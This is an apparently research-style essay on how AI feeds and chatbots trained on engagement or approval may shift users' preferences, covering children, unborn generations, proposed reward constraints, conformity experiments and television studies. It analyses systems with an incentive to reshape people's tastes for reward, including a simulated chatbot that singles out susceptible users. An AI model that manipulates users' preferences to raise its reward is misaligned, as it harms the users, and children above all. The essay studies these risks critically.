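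Lock-in can also affect small everyday choices. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. The person enjoys delivering finished dishes and at first has no interest in handling onions, but people in the game come to enjoy whatever they do. A robot that scores everything by the person's initial preferences has an incentive to keep them from picking up onions, even when handling onions would help the team.

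Natural shifts reward follows the course people's preferences would have taken without the system, so it doesn't tie them to the preferences they had on a particular date. But if Diana would never have taken up exercise by herself, the system gets no credit for the satisfaction she would find in it. Privileged reward could avoid this if the designer picked the right version of each person, such as the energetic Diana and the original Bob. Their cases have the same payoffs, so no formula based on payoffs alone can pick the right version in both, and someone has to decide which changes are good.

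Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both faults in these cases, mostly by having the system do nothing. Constrained real-time reward lets a system satisfy people's current preferences at each step only if those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, which rules out almost any system that people spend much time with.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence if every version of the person approves. For each set of preferences θ that the person could come to have, the policy must do at least as well as inaction: EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), where EU_θ is the expected total reward measured using θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Inaction always passes and is often the only policy that does.

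The rule considers every version of the person that some policy could produce, including versions that may never exist. Suppose Bob wants his news app to show him fact-checks, but the app could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate them. The rule forbids the app from showing the fact-checks, even if it never tries to convert him. An app that couldn't convert Bob would be allowed to show them. The rule therefore restricts a system more when it has more ways of changing someone. This is cautious for powerful systems, but it also means that preferences only the system's misconduct could create can rule out help the person wants now.

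ParetoUD may also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Every version of him would rather he drank more, so ParetoUD permits frightening him. But his rating of his own day drops from −1 to −5, because he is now worried and still falls short of his goal. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

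Some researchers conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD for recommending inaction in most realistic situations. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and proposes limiting it. At each step *t*, the designer measures the gap Δ(*t*) between the average preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline. The system must keep every gap below a fixed cap and the sum of the gaps within a total budget.

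The total budget limits how long a shift lasts as well as how large it is. If a music app leaves someone half a point fonder of string quartets than she would otherwise have been, the gap adds 0.5 to the sum at every step. A budget of 10 runs out after 20 steps, even if the app has stopped influencing her by then. Any lasting change eventually exceeds the budget, including one she is glad of.

In *Constructive Alignment*, the cap on each step is meant to limit how fast a system changes a person, but the formula limits how far the person is from the baseline. With a cap of 1, the formula would allow a system to raise someone's interest in running by a full point overnight, but not by a tenth of a point a week for twenty weeks, because the gap from the baseline would reach 2. To limit speed, the designer would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

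Averages can also hide large effects. Suppose a woman's interest in running would be 5 without the feed, and the feed is equally likely to move it to 2 or to 8. The expected interest is still 5, so the measured gap is zero. This would still count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, which compares the probabilities of all the ways her preferences could develop.

Unlike a path-specific objective, a limit doesn't remove the incentive to change people. A system that gains by influencing its users would still have a reason to change them as much as the limit allows, in whichever ways bring the most reward. *Constructive Alignment* adds other restrictions that might help, such as forbidding the system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. The paper reports no experiments and leaves designers to choose the distance measure,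 the limits and the baseline.

*Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline for measuring preference shifts should depend on what the system is for. In some settings, designers could compare the system with minimal intervention. For a teaching system, the baseline would be a human tutor, so the system could change a pupil's interests about as much as a good teacher would. If the baseline were no teaching, getting her interested in something new would use up the system's allowance for changing preferences.

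## Which findings carry over to children?

Most research on AI systems and preferences has studied adults, whose tastes were already fairly settled when measurement began. The argument about incentives applies to children almost unchanged, but the effect sizes don't, nor does the method of measuring change from a person's initial preferences.

### A cheaper change and a longer future

Children use the same kinds of systems as adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that more children are relying on personalized feeds while understanding little about how they work, according to MLex's *UK children increasingly rely on personalized feeds and AI, Ofcom research finds* (2026). Ofcom also found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend, according to DIGIT. In a Common Sense Media survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, described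 in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 72% had tried chatbots designed to mimic a human relationship, and 52% used them at least several times a month. These figures show that children are exposed to feeds and chatbots that could change them, but not whether such changes occur.

The causal diagrams for feeds don't depend on the user's age, and it is at least as plausible that recommendations affect a child's later interests as an adult's. The theorem that Carroll and colleagues proved in 2024 applies less well to children, because their preferences also change without the system's influence and often change back. But the simpler calculation of when later gains outweigh an early loss still works.

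Suppose a video app can turn users into fans of gaming clips, which it has in endless supply. In this invented example, converting an adult loses the app 60 minutes of watch time, because she skips whatever bores her, while converting a child loses only 20. Afterwards each of them watches two extra minutes a day, so the app recovers its loss after 30 days with the adult and after 10 with the child. If training counts the loss but only the first 20 days of extra watching, the same software with the same reward would have an incentive to convert the child but not the adult.

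The child may also remain a user for longer. If the adult leaves after 500 days and the child after 3,000, the total gains are 940 minutes for the adult and 5,980 for the child. But the extra years matter only if training counts rewards that far ahead, and with a 20-day horizon they add nothing.

When a child's preferences change easily, the app can also have less incentive to shift them. If the child's enthusiasm for gaming clips lasts eight days before her friends move on to something else, the app gets back only 16 of the 20 minutes it lost.

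### Change from what?

Initial preferences are a crude baseline for measuring preference shifts in adults, and for children they are close to useless over more than a year or two. A six-year-old who loves horse cartoons will probably have stopped watching them by sixteen, whatever anyone shows her. If we measure from her preferences at six, most of her growing up counts as a preference shift.

A child's tastes can be compared with those she would have developed without an app, but the difference doesn't measure how far she is from what she would have wanted by herself, because no upbringing is free of influence. Without the app, she would have spent the time with her brother, a television, a piano teacher or another app, and each would have shaped her tastes. Suppose that at sixteen her interest in music is 8 out of 10, and that it would have been 3 in a home without music, 7 with the piano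 teacher and 9 with the other app. The app has then raised her interest by 5 or by 1, or lowered it by 1, and each figure is correct for the alternative it is based on.

Friends influence adults too, so an adult's baseline shares some of this problem. But an adult had views before she used the app, and researchers could have asked her about them. Russell remarks that newborns lack the preferences of adults, so at some point early enough in a child's life, there are no such views to measure.

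A randomized experiment could still show that one feed leaves children more interested in music than another does, but researchers couldn't say that either group had kept its own preferences.

### Robots, dolls and wrong answers

The chatbot trials that found lasting effects recruited adults, so their results can't be used to predict how a month with a warm chatbot would affect a twelve-year-old. The effect might be larger because her expectations of friendship are less settled, or smaller because she sees her friends at school every day. Experiments on children have mostly tested something simpler, whether a child will give a wrong answer because a machine gave it first.

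*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant hears everyone else in the group say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, then answers. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer. In this study, the others were three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall.

Sixty adults took the test either alone, with three human actors, or with the robots. They made more mistakes when the human actors were wrong, but the robots had no detectable effect on them. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 took the test alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots made more mistakes than those who were alone when the robots were wrong, but not when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's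 mistakes matched the robots' answer.

The paper's title somewhat overstates this evidence. Children and adults took part in separate experiments, only 20 adults faced the robots, and the robots were closer in size to a child than to an adult. The children weren't tested with a human group, so it's unclear whether they would have followed classmates more readily than robots, or less. Adults don't always resist machines either. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 138 participants changed their judgments of someone's moral character 28% of the time under pressure from a group of avatars. It made no difference whether they thought people or AI controlled the avatars.

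Judging the length of a line is also very different from having a preference. *Follow (or don't follow) the crowd* (Flynn, Turner and Giraldeau, 2018) compared how young children conform to other people on visual judgments and on arbitrary preferences. More children conformed on the preferences, and three-year-olds conformed more than five-year-olds. Experiments with lines may therefore understate how readily young children copy preferences. But a child loses nothing by copying an arbitrary choice, and she may abandon it as soon as she leaves the room.

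*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing children's values. The researchers asked 40 children aged four to ten whether five things were OK. Two were moral matters, teasing and hitting another child, and three were matters of convention, such as wearing a costume to daycare. The children then answered again, 14 alone, 14 after an adult told them each thing was OK, and 12 after a talking doll told them so. A researcher spoke through the doll by remote control.

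Children with the doll changed more of their answers from "not OK" to "OK" than children who answered alone. The difference was statistically significant on the moral questions but not on the conventional ones. The pattern was the opposite with the adult. With 12 children and several comparisons, this is weak evidence, and some of the children may have been playing. One stared at the doll when it approved of teasing, disagreed, then started agreeing with it on the following questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that such children were testing the doll.

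The doll failed to get children to misbehave. The researchers gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to open it and left for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to look. Children with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds on average, while those with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds, slightly longer than children who were alone. One boy moved the box out of the doll's reach and told the doll it was being very naughty. A child can apparently repeat a machine's opinion about right and wrong without treating it as an authority to obey.

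A child may not hold the opinion she repeats. In *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, Lee and Song (2024) found that three-year-olds conformed more to a group's odd moral judgments when observers could see and hear them answer. That looks more like concern for what others think than a change of mind. The children in the robot and doll experiments also answered with others present, and neither experiment later retested them in private.

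Older students can change their answers after an argument as well as under pressure. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. All the students had already produced evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's solution immediately, 11 gave in after a debate and eight held out. Every student faced the robot, so the experiment can't show whether a confident classmate would have persuaded as many. It also tested a belief about geometry rather than a preference, and the students had good reason to revise that belief if they thought the robot knew more than they did.

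### Teenagers, chatbots and loneliness

No published experiment seems to have trained a feed or chatbot on minors' approval and then measured their preferences. Recent work mostly covers whom young people consult, what they trust and which chatbots they like.

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden gave six- and eight-year-olds 21 questions and let them put each one to either ChatGPT or a parent waiting in a nearby room. The children chose ChatGPT more often for questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). This gives a chatbot a chance to influence how a child understands her friends, but the choice isn't evidence that it has done so. A child might ask a machine an embarrassing question because she wouldn't care if it judged her.

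Younger children may also be worse at judging when to trust an answer. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built their own chatbots, and the researchers compared how much the students trusted the chatbots with a separate rating of how well they were designed. Middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the ratings justified, while high school students' trust matched the ratings more closely. The two groups worked in different settings, so age may not explain the difference. Robb reports that in the Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, trust in AI companions was limited and older teenagers were more sceptical than younger ones.

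In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents who preferred a "relational" chatbot, which talks like a friend, scored higher on anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and lower on the quality of their family relationships (46.6 against 51.9) than those who preferred a "transparent" one. A company that trained a chatbot on teenagers' approval could therefore get some of its most enthusiastic ratings for friend-like replies from anxious users. In the 2024 simulation of training on approval, a chatbot learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently from everyone else. Whether anything similar happens with anxious teenagers is unknown.

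The largest recent survey can't establish cause and effect. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, and 33% had used AI for company, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). They had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness after adjustment for other factors, Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports. The researchers caution that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both. The sample included some adults and wasn't random in 14 of the countries.

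Following the same people over time would at least show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports such a study, which followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, as measured by a single question about isolation. People who felt less connected, as measured more broadly, went on to use chatbots more. Research on young people lags behind, and a clinical review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes long-term studies of how chatbots affect them as a high priority.

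Evidence on feeds has a similar gap. Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026) reports on interviews with 40 children aged 8 to 16 who said they were spending more time online than they had planned or realized. Such a child may want exactly what she wanted before but be failing to act on it.

### A generation of Italian television viewers

The best evidence for effects that last into adulthood comes from commercial television, which had no algorithm. Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the 1980s with soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, and broadcast no news until 1991. About half the population could receive it well in 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access were more likely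 to vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, when he first ran for office in 1994, and that the effect persisted for five elections.

To separate the effect of television from other differences between towns, the researchers used differences in signal strength caused by terrain. For example, a hill might weaken the signal in one of two neighbouring towns that are equally far from a transmitter. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei's 2017 draft of the paper reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation stronger signal on people of different ages. These effects can be compared with how much television each age group watched in 1983.

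| Age | Average hours of television per day | Watched five hours or more | Effect on voting for Forza Italia (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 3.3 | 22% | +7.8 |
| 10–24 | 3.1 | 16% | Not significant |
| 25–44 | 2.6 | 10% | Not significant |
| 45–54 | 2.7 | 12% | Not significant |
| 55 and over | 3.0 | 17% | +9.8 |

An estimate from people in their thirties would have missed the effect on children. The table also suggests that influence doesn't simply decline with age. Television had no significant effect on the votes of teenagers and young adults, even though they watched about as much of it as the over-55s, so viewing time alone evidently doesn't explain the pattern.

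The two affected groups seem to have changed in different ways. Older viewers grew attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. Those who had been under ten scored lower as adults, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation in literacy, though the literacy result is less certain. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association.

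Interest in politics is arguably a preference, but the votes are harder to interpret. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) notes that there was no sign in surveys that viewers had become more conservative. In 2013, places with early access leaned towards the Five Star Movement, a new party with quite different policies but similarly simple language. These voters may have wanted much the same policies as their neighbours but found different politicians easy to listen to.

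The study is limited as evidence about AI systems. Mediaset sent the same programmes to every home and didn't adjust them to each child's reactions. The programmes' influence on viewers later benefited the party of Mediaset's owner, Berlusconi, but it didn't happen because of that benefit. By his own account and that of several associates, he had no intention of entering politics until 1992 or 1993, so he can't have been showing cartoons in 1984 to win votes ten years later.

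A few extra years of entertainment in childhood can affect people decades later, in ways that nobody was monitoring, and this finding does carry over. A broadcaster that tracked only which programmes children liked would not have noticed a problem.

### Do the shifts fade?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether an enthusiasm that a feed gives a child will last. Neither the robot experiment nor the doll experiment included a later test. It is reasonable to think that such an enthusiasm might fade quickly, because children's tastes change anyway. A boy who can name forty dinosaurs at five has often forgotten most of them by ten.

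In follow-ups with other groups, the effects of chatbot persuasion shrank in one study and grew in another. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with American voters, about a third of a partisan chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments moved them by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations at first, and by 1.0 to 2.1 during a two-week follow-up. That study had only 53 participants, and it would be surprising if effects so large held up in a bigger sample. Neither result is strong evidence about children, whose interests are also changing for many other reasons.

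Fading also matters less for somebody who uses a system every day. Suppose each day's use moves a girl's taste by 1 point, and a tenth of the accumulated shift fades overnight. The shift grows to about 10 points, where the daily loss equals the daily gain, and stays there as long as she keeps using the app. If she then stops, about 1 point is left after three weeks. Fading therefore protects her later, as an adult, much more than it does while she is a child still watching, and during that time the app gains extra watch time from the shift.

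Some effects may outlast the preference that led to them. A child who loses interest in gaming clips at twelve has still missed time she might have spent reading. The Italian results are consistent with this, since the differences in test scores were still there in 2012, after the programmes had ended.

### Keeping options open

If a child has no settled preferences to protect, judging influence on her requires another standard. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* offers one. A child can't exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, until she grows up, but adults can violate those rights in advance by closing off the choices. One of Feinberg's examples was Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

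Applied to a feed, the standard is whether a girl could still take up either running or cooking at eighteen, so nobody needs to know which she would have preferred. Researchers could measure whether she can follow a long argument, keep a friendship through a quarrel or stay with something difficult that isn't immediately fun. The Italian findings are more troubling by this standard than as evidence of a preference shift, because weaker numeracy and literacy leave a person with fewer options whatever she wants.

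This standard also captures some worries about AI companions better than the idea of changed tastes does. Researchers quoted in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) argue that teenagers who take difficult conversations to a chatbot may miss chances to learn how to have them with people. Young participants gave examples such as seeking a chatbot's validation after an argument with a partner. The researchers have not measured this loss of skill, but it is a harm that could occur even if a girl wanted close friends as much at eighteen as she had at twelve.

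No childhood keeps every option open, though. A girl who practises the violin for two hours a day gives up other things she could have been good at, but she will never play well if her parents stop her from committing to anything. Someone has to decide which options matter most, and families disagree about that. Feinberg's principle also permits a good deal of influence. If a feed shifted a six-year-old's interest from horses to dinosaurs because it had more dinosaur videos, it would close off nothing important, so the principle would give no reason to object, even though the feed had changed her for its operator's gain.

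### Asking the adult later

Under another standard, influence on a child is acceptable if she is glad, as an adult, of the tastes and habits she acquired. People often judge parents and teachers this way. This standard would allow piano lessons that a boy hated at nine but is grateful for now, even though a rule against overriding his wishes would have forbidden them.

Her answer is weak evidence if the same system helped to shape the person giving it. Her approval tells us less the more often people would approve of a bad influence. As an invented example, suppose the system is equally likely to have influenced her well or badly, and 90% of people later approve of a good influence. If only 20% approve of a bad one, her approval raises the chance that the influence was good from 50% to 82% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). But if the system also teaches people to value whatever it gives them, so that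 80% approve of a bad influence, her approval raises the chance only to 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)).

A system rewarded for users' later satisfaction would earn more reward by raising the second percentage. The tea drinker who became a contented coffee drinker raises the same problem, but she could compare her new taste with her old one. Someone who has used the system since she was four may have no preferences from before then to compare with her current ones.

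Her rejection would change the estimate more than her approval did. With the same numbers, 10% of people reject a good influence and 20% reject a bad one, so her rejection would lower the chance that the influence was good from 50% to 33%. It would not be conclusive, though, because some adults resent an upbringing that did them good.

Researchers could make approval more informative by asking people after a long break from the system, and after explaining what it rewarded and what it showed them. They could also compare adults who grew up with different systems. If each group approved of its own tastes and was glad not to have the other's, their approval would be very weak evidence of which system had treated children better.

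## Which findings carry over to people not yet born?

An AI system in use today could affect someone born in 2050 in three ways. It could change the adults who raise her and the culture she grows up in. It, or a successor trained on its data, could serve her from birth. It could also influence how many children people have and when, which would affect whether she exists.

### Rewards that end after weeks

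A system gains from shaping the preferences of people not yet born only if its reward includes them and its training gives it credit for effects that far ahead. Systems with published rewards seem to meet neither condition.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify chooses some podcasts by how much a listener engages with them over the next 60 days. Even 60 days is awkwardly long for the company, because a new show would be two months old before the first full result came in, so the software predicts the 60-day figure from the first days of listening.

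Pinterest, where people collect images, uses a shorter time horizon. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) found that occasional users who saved images and explored related ones in depth were more likely to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The company therefore began rewarding its ranking software for these behaviours. One of the rewards counts only what the user does within the same session. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest system, which connects saved images with return visits over a seven-day window.

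Some designs have no fixed cut-off. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) presents a system that adds up the time a user takes to return after each of her future sessions, giving later sessions less weight. This discounting makes distant effects negligible. If each day of delay multiplied an effect's weight by 0.99, an effect 100 days away would keep 37% of its weight, but one 25 years away would keep about one part in 10⁴⁰.

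The sum also covers only one user. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) likewise models a single listener's habits over several months. Suppose an app made a woman fond of true-crime podcasts and she passed the taste on to her daughter. The daughter's listening would count in her own record, so the recommendation that started it would get no credit. The app would have an incentive to change the daughter's tastes only once she started using it, and that incentive would be the same as for any other child.

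A company could still select for effects on the next generation without training for them. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, copying the best-scoring learners spread a habit that raised scores one round later, even when each comparison covered a single round. Over decades, a company might similarly keep a recommender because its users had grown up easy to please, in a culture the recommender had helped create. But the recommender would have to survive in recognizable form until those children became users, which seems unlikely because companies keep retraining and replacing such software.

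A machine built to maximize the total satisfaction of everyone who will ever live, without discounting the future, could have a strong incentive to change the culture. Suppose the change lowers the satisfaction of 100 living adults by 2 points each, or 200 in total, but makes later people easier to satisfy, which raises their satisfaction by 1 point each. If each later generation has 100 people, the first two offset the loss and every one after that adds 100 points to the total.

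### Scoring whoever exists

The closest existing finding to the third route is population change, in which a system's score rises because it is serving different people. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, some users came back more often than others until a single type made up nearly the whole audience. Births can also change a population, so a system that maximizes the average satisfaction of whoever exists can raise its score by affecting who is born, without making anyone more satisfied.

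Suppose 100 adults use a planning assistant that influences how many children they have. People rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 0 is a life just short of worth living. If the assistant encourages large families, the adults rate their lives at 7 and have 100 children in total, who will rate theirs at 5. If it encourages small families, the adults rate their lives at 6.8 and have 20 children in total, who will rate theirs at 9.

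| What the assistant maximizes | Large families | Small families |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction of everyone who exists | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Total satisfaction of everyone who exists | 1,200 | 860 |
| Total satisfaction of the adults already alive | 700 | 680 |

An assistant that maximizes the average rating encourages small families, even though this leaves every living adult worse off. It doesn't need to change what any particular person finds satisfying, because a child who would be fairly content with her life still counts against a policy if her rating would be below the average.

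Maximizing the total avoids that result but has another problem, because anyone who rates her life above zero adds to the score. A population of 10,100 people who all rate their lives at 0.2 scores 2,020, which beats both options in the table. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still find it repugnant, although some argue that it isn't or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

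Counting only the adults already alive removes any direct gain from changing who is born, but it also gives the children no weight. A policy that raised the adults' ratings to 7.1 and left 100 children with lives they rated at 1 would get the highest score, 710.

Ordinary product measures resemble these rules. Some are averages, such as a recommender's accuracy or its rating per user, and others are totals, such as viewing time. A company's choice between the two makes little difference to the unborn over 60 days, but it could matter a great deal over several generations.

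### Soap operas and family size

Brazilian television provides good evidence that mass media can change how many people are born. The Globo network began broadcasting in 1965 and gradually spread across the country over the following decades. Its popular evening soap operas (*novelas*) showed families much smaller than those of most viewers. In 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991.

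*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compares areas of Brazil that the television network Globo reached at different times. Women in areas with Globo were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a 5% reduction (about 95 births per 1,000 women instead of 100), according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). The effect is about as large as that of 1.6 more years of schooling for women, and it accounts for about 7% of Brazil's overall decline in fertility.

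Two findings make it less likely that Globo simply arrived first in places where families were already shrinking. Brazilian governments handed out broadcasting licences largely to political allies, and in a 2008 draft La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births before the signal arrived. They also looked at a rival network that relied on imported programmes, which viewers generally didn't see as realistic portraits of Brazil. Its arrival had no significant effect on births, so time spent watching television probably doesn't explain the result. Parents evidently paid attention to the characters. The 20 most popular baby names in an area had a 33% chance of including a main character's name from that year's novelas if the area received Globo, compared with 8.5% if it didn't.

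It is less clear that the novelas changed what women wanted, because the census recorded only births. Some women may have come to want fewer children, while others may have felt freer to stop at the number they had always wanted. Most of the effect came from women who stopped having children earlier, which fits either explanation.

Like the study of Italian television, this is only indirect evidence about AI, because no algorithm was involved. But Globo affected births without any apparent incentive to do so; if anything, smaller families meant fewer future viewers. A feed could therefore affect births too, even if a 60-day reward gives it no incentive to.

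### What do parents and cultures pass on?

For the first route to work, a system must change adults, and those adults must then raise children differently. Experiments on feeds and chatbots test only whether the adults change.

Children resemble their parents in at least one basic preference, willingness to take risks. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used German survey data on 3,751 people and both of their parents. Half of these sons and daughters were older than 23. People rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and answered questions about how far they trusted others. Parents who were more willing to take risks, or more trusting, tended to have children who were too. People's attitudes were also related to those prevailing in their region, even after the researchers accounted for their parents' attitudes. Trust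 is closer to a belief about how other people behave than to a preference.

Families share genes as well as homes, so this resemblance doesn't show how much of a *change* in a parent would reach her child. In the published version, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) report that socialization is important in passing these attitudes on. But a mother may pass on an attitude she picked up from an app at 30 less readily than one she has held all her life.

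Because children pick up tastes from their region as well as their parents, a system that nearly everyone uses can affect them more than one that few people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child takes on 15% of any shift in each parent's taste and 30% of any shift in the region's average. If an app shifts only her mother's taste by 1 point, the child's taste shifts by 0.15 points and her own future child's by about 0.02. If the app shifts every adult in the region by 1 point, those figures rise to 0.6 and 0.36. An experiment on scattered volunteers resembles the first case, while a popular app would be closer to the second. Small effects in such experiments are therefore less reassuring about the next generation than they look.

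A strategy that a machine discovered can also persist among people after the machine is gone. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people play a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each. The best strategy was to accept some early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach links worth 400 points each. The players formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. Each person in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then played for the next generation to watch.

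Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups worked out the best strategy, but in 9 of the 15 groups that started with machines, some people in every later generation used it. These groups outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by about 229 in the last, so the benefit seems to have shrunk but was still considerable.

The experiment's lasting effect was on how people solved a problem, and everyone could see that the method won points. Preferences usually have no such score. In an accompanying computer simulation, the machines had no lasting effect when learners copied someone at random rather than the best performer. A preference might still spread because it is popular, but the experiment doesn't test that. The generations in the experiment were also successive groups of paid players, not parents and children.

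Language models could also connect generations, because companies train them on what people write and people then learn from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop can entrench a group's existing beliefs and values. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person combines her own observations with the AI's view, without realizing that the AI's view already includes hers. She counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident, and the AI then learns from her again. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false answer whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. However, people may give less weight to a source that pools many strangers'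 views, so the condition doesn't automatically hold in large groups.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after such switches, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

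Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The conversations record behaviour, and people may bring different tasks to a new AI model without any change in their values. The mathematical model concerns beliefs about a question with a right answer. Neither the mathematical model nor the year of conversations includes anyone born after the feedback loop between people and AI began. The work is most useful for showing how a system could narrow what later generations learn even if its reward didn't favour doing so.

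### A system that knows the parents first

An AI assistant that serves someone from birth has to start with some guess about what she values, before she has values to learn. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer a model that helps to show how much the guess matters, although the basic version has a population of existing users and no births. Each user has values V, and her assistant keeps a record of them, M. At every step, three things happen:

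- The record moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values.
- The assistant pulls her values towards the record, by α(M − V).
- Experience pulls her towards the values that suit present conditions, E, by w(E − V).

Suppose a newborn's assistant starts with a record of her parents' position, 2 on some scale, while conditions in her lifetime favour 8. Suppose also that the record and the conditions pull on her equally, and ignore friends' influence and random exploration, which the full model includes. If the assistant never updates its record, she settles at 5. If it does, she and the record both eventually reach 8, but a small λ, so that the record updates slowly, could delay this until well into adulthood.

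Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an assistant that doesn't adapt can lock people into outdated values. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their recorded values, and it doesn't show how strongly real assistants do this. If they do, a child served from birth could keep values closer to those of her parents' generation than she otherwise would have, even if the assistant gained nothing from it. Her assistant couldn't begin by asking her what she wants, as an adult's could.

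### When the alternative has different people in it

Which child a couple has depends on small accidents of timing, because if they had conceived even a moment later, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg. A feed that keeps a couple watching for ten more minutes one evening could therefore change which child they have. If hundreds of millions of people used an AI system, then after several generations, probably few of the people alive would also have been born without it. Parfit made a similar point by asking how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

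He used this fact to raise the non-identity problem. In his best-known example, a community can either conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. It seems clearly wrong. But the choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, depletion doesn't seem to have made any of them worse off. Anyone who thinks an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone must then conclude there was nothing wrong with depletion.

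The same reasoning applies to claims about preference shifts. Suppose a country chooses in 2026 between two AI companions for general use, and that people who grow up with the first come to prefer solitude. Mia, born in 2050, would rather be alone than with friends. But if the country had chosen the other companion, Mia would never have been born, so there are no preferences she would otherwise have had against which to measure a shift. It is also hard to say the choice wronged her, since it is one of the reasons she exists.

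Two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues studied, natural shifts reward and ParetoUD, depend on a comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing. Neither gives a clear answer for somebody who exists only because the system acted.

The non-identity problem mostly disappears once a child has been conceived. Mia is the same girl whichever app she gets at the age of four. Serving people from birth therefore raises much the same measurement difficulties as serving children, whereas changing the culture before they are conceived raises the full non-identity problem.

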